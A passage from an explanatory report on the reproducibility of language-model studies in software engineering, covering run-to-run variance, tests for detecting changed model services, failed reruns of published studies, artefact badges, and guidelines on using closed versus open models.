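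The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this. The variation is probably because the API responds more slowly when busy and agents run out of time. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of differences of less than 3 points between agents unless the equipment was the same. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead of 2.2 points over GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is below that threshold, though OpenAI may well have used the same equipment for both.

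The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set resource limits for version 4.0, and now give agents eight hours for each task. They also changed how they number versions to show when old scores stop being comparable. Developers have to run their agents again when the first number changes, but only need to regrade the old attempts when just the second does.

### Error bars

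Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks in one run. The usual formula for the standard error, which describes how far such a score typically strays by chance, gives

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from 66% to 74%. This estimates how well the model would do on tasks of the same kind in general, on the assumption that the 500 are a random sample of them.

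The 2 points already include the variation between runs, so adding a separate allowance for it would count it twice. The share of the uncertainty that comes from the runs depends on how consistently the model solves each task. If the model always solved 350 of the tasks and never solved the other 150, every run would give 70%, and all the uncertainty would come from the choice of tasks. If it had a 70% chance of solving each task, the choice of tasks would not matter, and all the uncertainty would come from the runs.

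Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Variances, which are squared standard deviations, can be added and subtracted. The total is 2.05² = 4.20, and the runs account for 1.5² = 2.25 of it, which leaves 1.95 for the choice of tasks. Averaging m runs divides only the part that comes from the runs:

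standard error = √(1.95 + 2.25/m)

| Runs of all 500 tasks | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.47 |
| unlimited | 1.40 |

The first few repeats reduce the error most, and no number of repeats can bring it below 1.40. Running 2,000 tasks once would take as many attempts as running 500 tasks four times, but would reduce the error to about 1.0. However, new tasks are often much harder to obtain than new runs.

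The calculation is different for someone who only wants to know which of two agents is better on these particular 500 tasks. The choice of tasks then no longer matters, but both agents' scores vary between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points each, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead means very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

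2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5²/d²

runs. That is 9 runs each for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point, as Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate.

These numbers depend on the model and the benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to measure the variation in their own tests rather than assume that the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points applies everywhere. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications, ran several closed models three times each through their official APIs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the grades was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were 0.001 apart in the main results, which is too little to rank them. Three runs give only a rough estimate of each model's variation, and they don't show how much the grades depend on the choice of applications.

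Researchers who run an agent several times also need to report the average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the average by chance, which is enough to look like an improvement.

Repeated runs are becoming standard for agents. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task and that the DeepSWE benchmark uses four. Fine-tuning also needs to be repeated, because training involves chance too. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results.

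Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that affects every run in the same way. If one laboratory gives agents more memory than another, each laboratory's scores can be very consistent across runs and still differ from the other's by several points.

### Testing whether a service has changed

Replies to the same request can vary even when the service stays the same, so two different replies do not show that a provider has changed it. To detect a change, an outsider has to compare many replies and test whether they differ more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to do this using only the text of the replies.

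The tester first chooses about 20 to 25 prompts, ideally similar to the real task. They then collect around ten answers to each prompt from a reference, such as an open model running on their own computer, and from the service under test. Both must use the same settings, including the temperature.

The next step is to measure how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. It averages this count over pairs from the reference, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the sources is then

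(average within the reference) + (average within the service) − 2 × (average across the two)

If two answers from the same source match at 60 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 50, the distance is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. If both sources are the same model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero.

To find out whether chance could explain a distance of 20, the tester pools all the answers, divides them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how large the distance gets when the groups differ only by chance. If fewer than 1% of the random divisions give a distance of 20 or more, the tester can conclude that the two sources probably differ.

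In trials with known changes, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. The changes included storing the model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory, and adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text it generates.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared the services' answers with those from Meta's published weights, and 11 services differed. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not learn of the study until it was published.

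A service that fails the test is not necessarily worse. On HumanEval, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. The test also does not identify the cause of a failure, which could be altered weights, a hidden instruction or a setting that the provider handles differently.

A reference is harder to get for closed models, because outsiders do not have the weights. They can use earlier answers from the same service instead, but only if someone collected enough of them at the time. The test can then show whether the service has changed since that date, but not whether it was originally serving the advertised model. It would also probably miss rare faults. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two bad ones.

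*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which unofficially resell access to models such as GPT-5. It combines Model Equality Testing with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that tries to identify a model from its replies. The two methods largely agreed. For instance, both found that one reseller's "GPT-4o mini" and "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's versions. The official API supplied the reference, so the approach works for closed models as long as their owners still offer them. According to the paper, passing an equality test does not certify the service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A reseller could still use a cheaper model for other prompts or at other times.

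## What happened when published studies were rerun

Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun experiments from papers at two leading 2024 conferences, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and the conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE), to check whether the published scores held up. They managed to run only five studies and fully reproduced none.

### From 85 papers to five

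The study started with the 78 ICSE papers that had language-model experiments. Few of these came with usable code, so the study added seven ASE papers whose artefacts had earned an ACM badge. Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those 69 seemed to have complete artefacts, but 13 of these turned out to be unusable.

Most of the 85 papers could not be rerun because too little material was available. Researchers had published no code or data for 35 of them, and another 15 were missing too much to restore. Eight papers identified the model just as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 gave the temperature.

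The 18 more promising studies had problems too. Six had missing files, and six had trouble with software package versions. Five had coding errors, such as hard-coded file paths, and five relied on withdrawn models.

Of these problems, only model withdrawal was specific to commercial models, and outsiders cannot fix it. Three of the 13 failed cases relied on a withdrawn model, but each also had another problem. Two had coding errors, and the third called an outdated API.

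### Repeated runs and an interval

Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five remaining studies up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. They wanted an independent test, so they did not ask the original researchers for help.

To judge whether a published score was plausible, Angermeir and colleagues used the Bayesian bootstrap. They gave each of the 30 new scores a random weight, then found the value with 2.5% of the total weight below it and the value with 97.5% below it. They repeated this 10,000 times with new weights and averaged each of the two values. They considered a published score likely to be reproducible if it lay between the two averages.

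This interval cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest rerun scores, which makes it slightly too narrow. If nothing has changed since the original study, the published score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 31 scores (30 reruns and the published score). It will rank first or last in 2 of 31 cases, or about 6.5%. With 15 reruns, this rises to 2 in 16, or 12.5%. A published score just outside the interval is therefore weak evidence of a change.

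The interval is also wider when the scores vary more, so a very noisy measure can count as reproduced even if the published score was far from the typical rerun, and a very steady one can fail because of a tiny difference.

### Code translation

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on translating programs between languages and counted a translation as successful if it compiled, ran and passed the tests. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the part in which GPT-4 translated each of 200 Python programs and 200 Go programs into four other languages.

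GPT-4 originally succeeded on 79.9% of the translations from Python and 85.5% of those from Go. In 15 reruns, which cost about $30 each, the intervals for its success rate were 45.6% to 55.3% for Python and 50.1% to 54.5% for Go.

Pan and colleagues ran each translation only once, but with 800 translations from each language, the standard error of the 79.9% is about 1.4 percentage points. The median rerun was 28 points lower, a gap too large for chance to explain.

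The paper's broader conclusions are less affected. Pan and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet reliable enough to automate translation, and the lower scores strengthen that conclusion. GPT-4 was also the best model they tested, and its median of about 52% in the reruns is still above the original scores of the runner-up, StarCoder (33.3% from Python and 42.0% from Go). But GPT-4's lead on Go programs shrinks from 43.5 points to about 10. Even that comparison is uncertain because nobody reran StarCoder, and its scores might also have fallen if the test equipment caused the drop.

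### Code summaries

Ahmed and Devanbu (2023) proposed a prompting method called ASAP in *Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts (for Code Summarization)*. Their baseline prompt contained the function to summarise and three similar functions with their comments. ASAP adds facts that ordinary software can extract from the code: the project's name and the file's location, the role of each name (such as parameter or function), and how data passes between variables.

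The table shows BLEU scores for GPT-3.5.

| Language | Baseline, published | ASAP, published | ASAP, interval from 30 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 16.68 | 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Python | 15.01 | 16.38 | 14.51 to 15.49 |
| PHP | 18.48 | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 |

None of the published scores, including those for the baseline, fell within its interval. In the reruns, ASAP was still slightly better than the baseline for Java, but it was worse for Python and PHP. This reversal matters more than the changes in the scores, because the study was meant to show that one prompt was better than the other, and any change in the model would have affected both.

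The published gains with GPT-3.5 were small, at 0.3, 1.4 and 1.5 BLEU points. Ahmed and Devanbu cite research suggesting that people are likely to notice an improvement only if it is at least 2 points, and they found that the gain for Java was not statistically significant.

ASAP's gains were larger with older models. With code-davinci-002, the Codex model used for most of the paper, ASAP raised the PHP score from 28.42 to 33.52. Codex is no longer available, so outsiders cannot check this result. The reruns weaken only the claim that ASAP also works with newer models.

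### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `[0-9]+` matches any run of one or more digits. In *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval*, Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models to write ten regular expressions for each of 762 descriptions from a public library. They measured whether the answers were correct and whether an attacker could exploit them.

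One of their examples of an unsafe pattern is `A(B|C+)+D`, which matches strings that start with A, end with D and have Bs or Cs in between. If a string is an A followed by 30 Cs and an X, there is no match, but a program may try all 2²⁹ (more than 500 million) ways of dividing the Cs into groups before it gives up. An attacker can send such strings to make a website stop responding.

Angermeir and colleagues checked 26 of the published values for GPT-3.5, and only five fell within the intervals from the reruns. In one case that fell outside, the original paper reported that a single answer was equivalent to the reference pattern for 11.8% of descriptions, while the reruns gave between 7.5% and 9.2%.

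Four of the five matching values were rates of unsafe patterns, some based on very few cases. One of the two tools that searched for these patterns had flagged 0.28% of GPT-3.5's 7,620 answers, or about 21. The interval from the reruns was 0.25% to 0.43%, or about 19 to 33 answers. With so few cases, the rate varies considerably from run to run, which makes a match more likely.

Angermeir and colleagues add that the other 21 values at least showed the same trends, such as a higher score with ten answers than with one. The higher score with ten answers is not evidence of reproducibility, because extra answers can never lower the score.

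### Vulnerability detection

About two-thirds of the results that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 fell within their intervals. But some scores varied so much that a match meant little. When the prompt included one randomly chosen example, precision ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs, while accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%.

Precision varied so much because GPT-3.5 flagged very few functions. On a balanced test set, the number it flagged can be worked out from the two scores:

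number flagged = 368 × (accuracy − 0.5) / (2 × precision − 1)

The published accuracy of 51.8% and precision of 75.2% imply that the model flagged about 13 of the 368 functions as vulnerable, and that about 10 of those really were. Three more false alarms would have lowered precision from 77% (10 of 13) to 63% (10 of 16), but accuracy by less than a percentage point. The interval for precision, 53% to 81%, includes both the published value and values barely better than guessing.

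The reruns also did not check the original study's most important results, which were that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate than CodeBERT. Angermeir and colleagues could not run the most accurate prompt for GPT-3.5 because the code did not handle prompts that were too long for the model. They also skipped GPT-4, which the original study had tested on only half of the functions.

### Log parsing

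*Stronger, Cheaper and Demonstration-Free Log Parsing with LLMs* (Xiao, Le and Zhang, 2024) had the most stable results. Programs record events in logs, in lines such as "Failed to report rdd_5_1 to master; giving up". A log parser separates the fixed text from the parts that change, here giving the template "Failed to report <\*> to master; giving up".

Large systems can write 100 million log lines an hour. Xiao and colleagues calculate that sending that many lines to GPT-3.5 one at a time would cost about $6,050. Their tool, LogBatcher, first hides obvious variables such as numbers and web addresses, then groups lines that share distinctive words. It compares each group with the templates it has already found and sends the model a varied sample of the remaining lines.

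Angermeir and colleagues ran LogBatcher 30 times on 16 sets of logs. For each set, they measured group accuracy, which is the share of lines that the parser grouped correctly with others of the same kind, and how similar its templates were to the correct ones. Of the 32 published scores, 25 fell within the intervals from the reruns, and the other seven were close. On logs from Mac computers, for example, the published group accuracy was 0.857, while the reruns reached at least 0.912.

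The design probably explains some of this stability. Ordinary software does most of the processing, and the model's task is narrow and usually has one correct answer. On one set of logs, the interval for template similarity was only 0.952 to 0.953.

Even this study did not count as fully reproduced, but the standard is very strict because all 32 scores must fall within the range of the reruns. If each score has a 6.5% chance of falling outside that range when nothing has changed, and the scores are independent, the chance that all 32 fall inside is about 12%. The real chance is somewhat higher because some scores were identical in every run.

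### Model changes, faulty artefacts and chance

The reruns differed from the original experiments in several ways at once:

| Study | Model version in the original | Model version in the reruns | What else the rerun team had to supply or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | GPT-4, no date | gpt-4-0613 | Software to run programs in five languages |
| Summaries | GPT-3.5, no date | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Package versions and the settings for ASAP |
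| Regular expressions | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Code to calculate the scores |
| Vulnerability detection | GPT-3.5, no date | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Package versions and coding errors |
| Log parsing | A dated version | Not stated, presumably the same | Nothing for the two measures checked |

Angermeir and colleagues contradict themselves about Ahmed and Devanbu's summarisation study. They write in their text that neither the paper nor its code gave a specific version of GPT-3.5, but they record in their table of study characteristics that a version was fixed. Ahmed and Devanbu's results list the model only as "Turbo-GPT-3.5", which supports the account in the text.

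The reruns used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which dates from January 2024, so the three original GPT-3.5 studies almost certainly used an older snapshot. The change of snapshot could explain why ASAP stopped helping with Python and PHP. Or the rerun team may have set ASAP up differently, since they had no instructions and assumed they should switch on all of its additions.

It is also unclear how much of the regular-expression study was missing. Angermeir and colleagues report that they had to reconstruct the scoring code, but the instructions in Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues' online repository describe scripts for calculating several of the scores.

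The cause of the large fall in translation scores is unknown. One possible cause is that GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, which the reruns used, put formatting marks around its code. If the program that extracted the translations could not handle these marks, correct translations would have failed to compile. But Pan and colleagues may have used the same snapshot, which came out about two months before their paper.

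A fault in the rebuilt software could also explain the drops. If a broken compiler had made every translation into one of the four target languages fail, the average would have fallen by at most 25 points. The actual drops were 28 and 34 points, so a single broken compiler cannot fully explain them.

Scoring GPT-4's original translations with the rebuilt software would help to separate these causes. A score near 80% would mean that the new replies caused the discrepancy, and a score of about 50% would mean that the software did. Without this check, the reruns show that other researchers could not obtain the published numbers from the available materials, but not that those numbers were wrong.

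The log-parsing study is the only one of the five that clearly fixed a model version, and its results largely held. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise that a dated snapshot will not change, but Angermeir and colleagues draw no conclusion about the promise from so few cases. Their sample is also too small to show which practices make a study easier to reproduce.

### Problems in 640 papers

In a larger survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They inspected the papers, code and instructions but did not rerun any of the studies. Two of the researchers, Mohammed Latif Siddiq and Joanna Santos, had also worked on the regular-expression study.

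| Category | Example of a problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and licensing | No licence, or reliance on a restricted service | 35.9% |
| Code | Missing, private or incomplete code | 35.5% |
| Versions | No exact version for a model, dataset or package | 32.2% |
| Computing environment | No list of required software | 21.1% |
| Model details | Missing prompts or settings | 9.2% |
| Data | Unavailable or poorly described dataset | 8.0% |
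| Instructions | Missing or vague guidance | 3.6% |
| No problem found | | 13.3% |

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues describe 85 of the 640 papers (13.3%) as examples of durable work whose software runs in a container, a package that includes everything a program needs. But they also report that only 33 of the 640 supported Docker, the usual tool for making containers. The 13.3% is not the share of studies that others could successfully rerun.

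The survey also seems to undercount some categories. It found that 199 papers did not give their exact prompts, yet it lists only 59 under model details, the category meant to include missing prompts. The true share of papers without problems may therefore be lower than 13.3%.

Version problems affected 43.5% of the papers with an access or licensing problem and about 26% of the others. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues attribute this difference to the use of closed APIs.

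Version problems rose from 12.5% of papers in 2022 to 39.0% in 2024 and 40.8% in 2025. Code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. Both trends are uncertain because the mix of papers also changed. The early papers came from many journals, conferences and preprint sites, while all the 2025 papers came from ICSE and another leading conference. The version category also includes datasets and ordinary software packages, so its growth does not come only from undated models.

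The survey gives a more favourable picture of 2024 than Angermeir and colleagues do. It found code problems in 22.8% of that year's papers, whereas 59% of the 85 papers Angermeir and colleagues examined had no artefacts or had ones that were incomplete beyond repair. The samples differ, since theirs included short papers and the survey mostly excluded them. A missing file is also easier to overlook when reading a repository than when trying to run it.

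### What artefact badges guarantee

Besides the badges for confirmed results, conferences can award three ACM badges for the artefacts. "Available" means the artefacts are in a public archive. "Functional" means reviewers could run them, and "Reusable" means they are also documented well enough for others to build on.

In Angermeir and colleagues' sample, 18 of the 85 papers had a badge, but none had a badge for confirmed results. They report that 16 had the Reusable badge, although their counts for the two conferences add up to 15. Eight of these papers did not meet the standard a year later. Four had incomplete artefacts, three had artefacts that did not work, and one had inadequate instructions.

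Most of the badged artefacts had not changed since 2024, so the missing files were probably missing when reviewers awarded the badges. Some of the broken code may have stopped working because other software had changed.

Badges did not predict the outcome of the five reruns either. The translation and regular-expression studies had badges for evaluated artefacts, and most of their results did not hold. The vulnerability study had no such badge but was partly reproducible.

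The 640-paper survey suggests that papers with badges tend to have fewer problems of some kinds. The next table uses the survey's counts to compare the 34 papers from 2025 that had a badge with the 135 that did not.

| Problem | With a badge | Without a badge |
|---|---|---|
| Access and licensing | 18% | 46% |
| Code | 21% | 34% |
| Computing environment | 12% | 24% |
| Versions | 50% | 39% |

The difference in access and licensing is probably too large to be due to chance. The difference in versions could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that badged papers were worse, but there is no sign that they were better. Researchers who apply for a badge may be more careful in general, in which case the badge would not be the cause of the differences.

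Of the 17 papers from 2025 with all three artefact badges, eight had version problems and five had code problems. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues also write that over 40% of "functional" artefacts from 2024 and 2025 fail within months. They inspected the files rather than running them repeatedly, so this figure is better read as the share of artefacts with a visible weakness, such as a package without a fixed version, that could make them fail later.

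## Whether and how to use closed models in research

The failed reruns raise the question of whether researchers should use closed models at all. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models are currently unsuitable for most research about language models. Their argument applies to studies whose results are meant to hold beyond the day of the test.

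### What each kind of claim requires

A study of program repair might count how many faulty programs a model fixes, either to evaluate that model or to compare it with others. It might also try to explain a result, for example by asking whether training on code made a model better at repair. Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that closed models cause for such studies.

A past result from a closed model is evidence about future results only if the model's name still refers to the same system. A provider could ensure this by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all of this. Dated snapshots partly solve the problem because OpenAI promises not to change them, but it still shuts them down. The criticism therefore applies more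 strongly to chat websites, which are Michaelov and colleagues' example of a closed model, than to API snapshots.

The credit assignment problem arises because a service can combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which access to a calculator improved a model's arithmetic. If a closed service with a hidden calculator beats an open model without one, researchers can't tell from the scores which language model is better at arithmetic. They could still compare the two as complete products if the versions were stable, but could not say why one did better.

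The information restriction problem is that closed services mostly return only text. For example, the last line of the faulty `gcd` function from QuixBugs calls `gcd(a % b, b)` when it should call `gcd(b, a % b)`. With an open model, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions of the line. Some closed APIs report probabilities for text the model generates, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early commercial model, that reports them for text the researcher chooses.

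Asking the model which line is correct would instead test its ability to answer questions about code. Michaelov and colleagues note that, in research on grammar, this change of task seems to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Researchers could also sample 1,000 answers and count how often each line appears. That would estimate a probability of 10% to within about 2 percentage points, but a line with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly not appear.

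The table summarises which kind of model Michaelov and colleagues consider sufficient for each aim.

| Aim | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system did a task once | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluate a model | Only with stable versions | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only with stable versions and a way to separate the model from the rest of the service | Sufficient |
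| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only with both of these and more information about the outputs | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient, but may also require training data or code |

### When a closed model is a reasonable choice

One reply is that researchers need to study closed models because people use them. Michaelov and colleagues accept this for research on how AI affects people, including the harm it can do. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge that researchers often cannot substitute an open model when they observe engineers using a particular product.

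This reply supports claims about a product and its users at a particular time. For instance, Shin and colleagues' experiment with students and professionals using GPT-4 showed how people steered ChatGPT in 2023. We would need other evidence to show that general models are better than specialised ones, or that a later ChatGPT would have helped the participants as much.

More generally, Baltes and colleagues consider evaluating an opaque system a valid scientific contribution, but the harder the system is for others to obtain and inspect, the weaker the contribution. They add that researchers must fully disclose their instruments, even when they cannot disclose the system they study.

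That distinction matters when a closed model grades other models' answers, because the model is then an instrument. Taken literally, the rule would exclude closed models as judges, since nobody outside the company can fully describe them. Yet the same guidelines allow closed judges and only advise researchers to compare their verdicts with an open model's. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide from an index that promotes open models, warns that studies with closed judges are especially vulnerable to model withdrawals. If the company withdraws the judge, nobody can grade new answers on the same scale, even if the models under test are still available.

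Another reply is that closed models have often been the most capable. Baltes and colleagues note that using only weaker open models can make it hard to show that a new method is a clear improvement. Michaelov and colleagues respond that claims that a closed model performs better need evidence that the comparison was sound, and that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model.

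Their response is convincing for small differences between published scores, but less so for a large difference between models tested on the same new problems in the same week. If a closed service repairs 80% of the bugs and an open model repairs 40%, later version changes cannot explain the gap, though hidden tools might. The result supports the claim that the service was better at that task at the time, which may be all a team choosing a product needs to know.

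According to Baltes and colleagues, open models often lag behind the most advanced closed ones on common benchmarks. A study of the newest abilities may therefore need a closed model, but the gap on a particular task may be larger or smaller than the benchmarks suggest.

A dated result can also prove that something was possible. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this purpose and as a rough, unstable upper baseline for open models. They also accept them for producing solutions that others can verify, such as mathematical proofs. Similarly, a decompiled function that compiles to the same bytes as the original remains correct after the model that wrote it is no longer available.

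Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it succeeds, and one success is weak evidence of that. In a study by Sobania and colleagues, ChatGPT fixed 19 of the QuixBugs programs at least once, but only two of them every time. If the model had memorised a fix, producing it would not show that the model could fix a new bug.

### What an open model makes possible

An open model's weights are a file that researchers can copy and keep. To show exactly which file they used, they can publish its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Baltes and colleagues give the example of llama3.3 with the tag 70b-instruct-q8_0 and the checksum d5b5e1b84868. Others can run this model with a single command in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

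The tag shows that the model has 70 billion weights and stores them at about 8 bits each. The weights alone take at least 70 GB of memory, far more than most laptops have. Storing them at 4 bits would halve the memory needed but could change the answers, so Baltes and colleagues advise researchers to report how many bits they used. Even with the same file and settings, different hardware or software can produce different answers.

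Researchers without suitable hardware can rent access to an open model, but the hosted model may not match the published one. About a third of the Llama services that Gao and colleagues tested differed detectably from Meta's published weights, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic in writing that such services resolve the versioning problem. Renting is safer if researchers also run a sample of the prompts on the published weights. For work on a model's internal workings, Michaelov and colleagues point to publicly funded services in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

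Published weights don't reveal what the model was trained on, so contamination can affect open models too. To study how training data influences behaviour, researchers need models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, whose developers also published the data, the training code and the weights from different stages of training.

Using an open model as a baseline can help explain why a rerun of a closed model fails, though it does not make the closed model's score repeatable. If the open model scores the same as before and the closed model does not, the scoring software probably still works and the closed service has probably changed. If both scores fall by a similar amount, the software is the more likely cause. Pan and colleagues' translation study included StarCoder, an open model, but Angermeir and colleagues reran only GPT-4, whose score fell by about 30 points. Rerunning StarCoder as well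 could have helped them find out why.

Blankvoort argues for using strictly open models wherever possible and giving closed ones a limited role. That seems a reasonable default for claims about language models in general, since a study of only closed models would also miss much of the variety in how developers build them.

### Remedies and what they fix

In 2024, Sallou and colleagues proposed early guidelines for handling problems with closed models, leaked test data and reproducibility. The guidelines are for providers as well as researchers, because researchers cannot keep a closed model available themselves.

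Baltes and 21 colleagues built on that work with eight more detailed guidelines, which they last revised in May 2026. They use "must" for requirements and "should" for practices that researchers may skip if they briefly explain why. The requirements apply only to researchers who choose to follow the guidelines.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Status in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| State the exact model version, settings and test dates | Readers cannot tell what produced the score | Required |
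| Publish all prompts | Other teams have to guess the wording | Required, except for confidential material |
| Publish the raw replies | The model changes or disappears | Advised; required, with privacy exceptions, in studies of how engineers use AI tools |
| Repeat the runs | A single run may be unusually good or bad | Advised |
| Use statistical tests to compare models | A chance difference looks real | Required |
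| Include an open model | Outsiders cannot rerun any part of the study | Advised; required in benchmark studies |
| Discuss possible contamination | Readers mistake memorised answers for ability | Required |
| Consider new or rewritten problems for closed models | The model may have seen the old ones | Advised |

None of these practices can replace the others. An exact version name identifies the model but does not keep it available. Thirty runs on one day measure that day's variation, but they cannot show whether the service will change next month. New problems reduce the risk of memorisation only until a later model trains on them.

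Some of the advice is already hard to follow because OpenAI has deprecated both the system fingerprint, which Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting, and the seed, which they suggest fixing. This makes it more important to report test dates, which readers can compare with a provider's notices of faults and version changes.

Surprisingly, the guidelines only advise most researchers to publish the raw replies, rather than requiring it. When a closed model shuts down, the replies are the only direct evidence left of what it did. Baltes and colleagues compare them to interview transcripts, since a service may answer the same question differently two months later. Requiring researchers to publish them, with exceptions for private or confidential data, would add little work to most code studies.

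Agents need more documentation because their results depend on more than the prompt. Baltes and colleagues require researchers to summarise which tools the agent could use and to describe any files of standing instructions, such as `AGENTS.md`. They also advise publishing a record of each tool call and its result. Without that record, readers may not be able to tell whether an agent failed because it misunderstood the bug or because a command ran out of memory.

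The guidelines also prohibit researchers from justifying a measure solely by its use in earlier papers. Researchers who evaluate code summaries with BLEU, for example, would have to explain why it suits their purpose.

Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, in which 64.0% reported results from a single pass without controlling for randomness and 82.5% did not address contamination.

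### Conference rules

Few conferences, if any, seem to require researchers to follow guidelines like these. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of only one policy on studying closed models, from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language processing conferences. The policy tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. This relieves researchers of pressure to add a closed model, but does not restrict those who choose to use one.

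The ACM requires authors to disclose generative AI that they use to create content in a paper. Baltes and colleagues point out that disclosure alone is not enough to repeat an experiment. Readers also need to know the version and how the researchers used it.

In October 2026, ESEIW (2026), a week of events on empirical software engineering in Munich, offered a half-day tutorial on the new guidelines. Participants could practise applying them to their own studies and suggest changes. The tutorial shows interest among researchers, but it does not require anyone who submits a paper to follow the guidelines.

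Michaelov and colleagues suggest that conferences require a checklist. Researchers would state whether their paper makes claims about a model that go beyond the test itself. If it does, they would also state whether the exact system is identifiable, stable and available to others, and whether the paper gives enough information to support its claims. Most researchers who study closed models would have to answer "no" to the question about stability and availability, and justify their choice of model.

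Siddiq and colleagues instead propose replacing the all-or-nothing badge with a scale of several reproducibility levels. They developed the scale after finding that badges often show only that files exist.

Reviewers get conflicting advice about how strict to be. Michaelov and colleagues consider drawing conclusions from closed models without dealing with these problems valid grounds for rejection. Baltes and colleagues usually recommend a minor revision when a paper omits the model version or prompt, and they tell reviewers not to demand the impossible.

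If a paper reports only how one model snapshot performed in one month, adding the missing details may be enough. If it concludes from the same test that general models are better than specialised ones, the researchers need more evidence or a narrower conclusion, because better documentation will not support that claim.

### A methods paragraph for a repair study

For an invented study of program repair, the methods paragraph could read:

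> We tested the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 through OpenAI's API from 2 to 6 November 2026. As an open baseline, we ran llama3.3 (tag 70b-instruct-q8_0, checksum d5b5e1b84868) in Ollama on two 80 GB GPUs. We collected 120 bugs that developers of 24 open-source Python projects had fixed between 1 July and 30 September 2026, after the release of both models. Each prompt contained the faulty function, the name of one failing test and its error message, but no worked examples. We developed the prompt on 20 other bugs and used the same wording for both models. We sent each prompt five times in separate requests, with a temperature of 1, a limit of 4,096 output tokens and no tools. We left the other settings at their defaults, which we list in our archive. A script extracted the first code block from each reply, or the whole reply if it had no code block, and replaced the faulty function with it.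 We counted a repair as correct if it passed the project's full test suite and two developers, who did not know which model had written it, agreed that it fixed the bug. We report each model's average over the five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from resampling the 120 bugs, and compare the models with a paired permutation test. Our archive contains all prompts, all 1,200 raw replies with their dates and returned model names, the developers' verdicts, our scripts, and containers with the software for running the tests.

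OpenAI is due to shut down this snapshot on 14 January 2027. The table shows what a reader could check after that.

| Question | Can a reader still check? |
|---|---|
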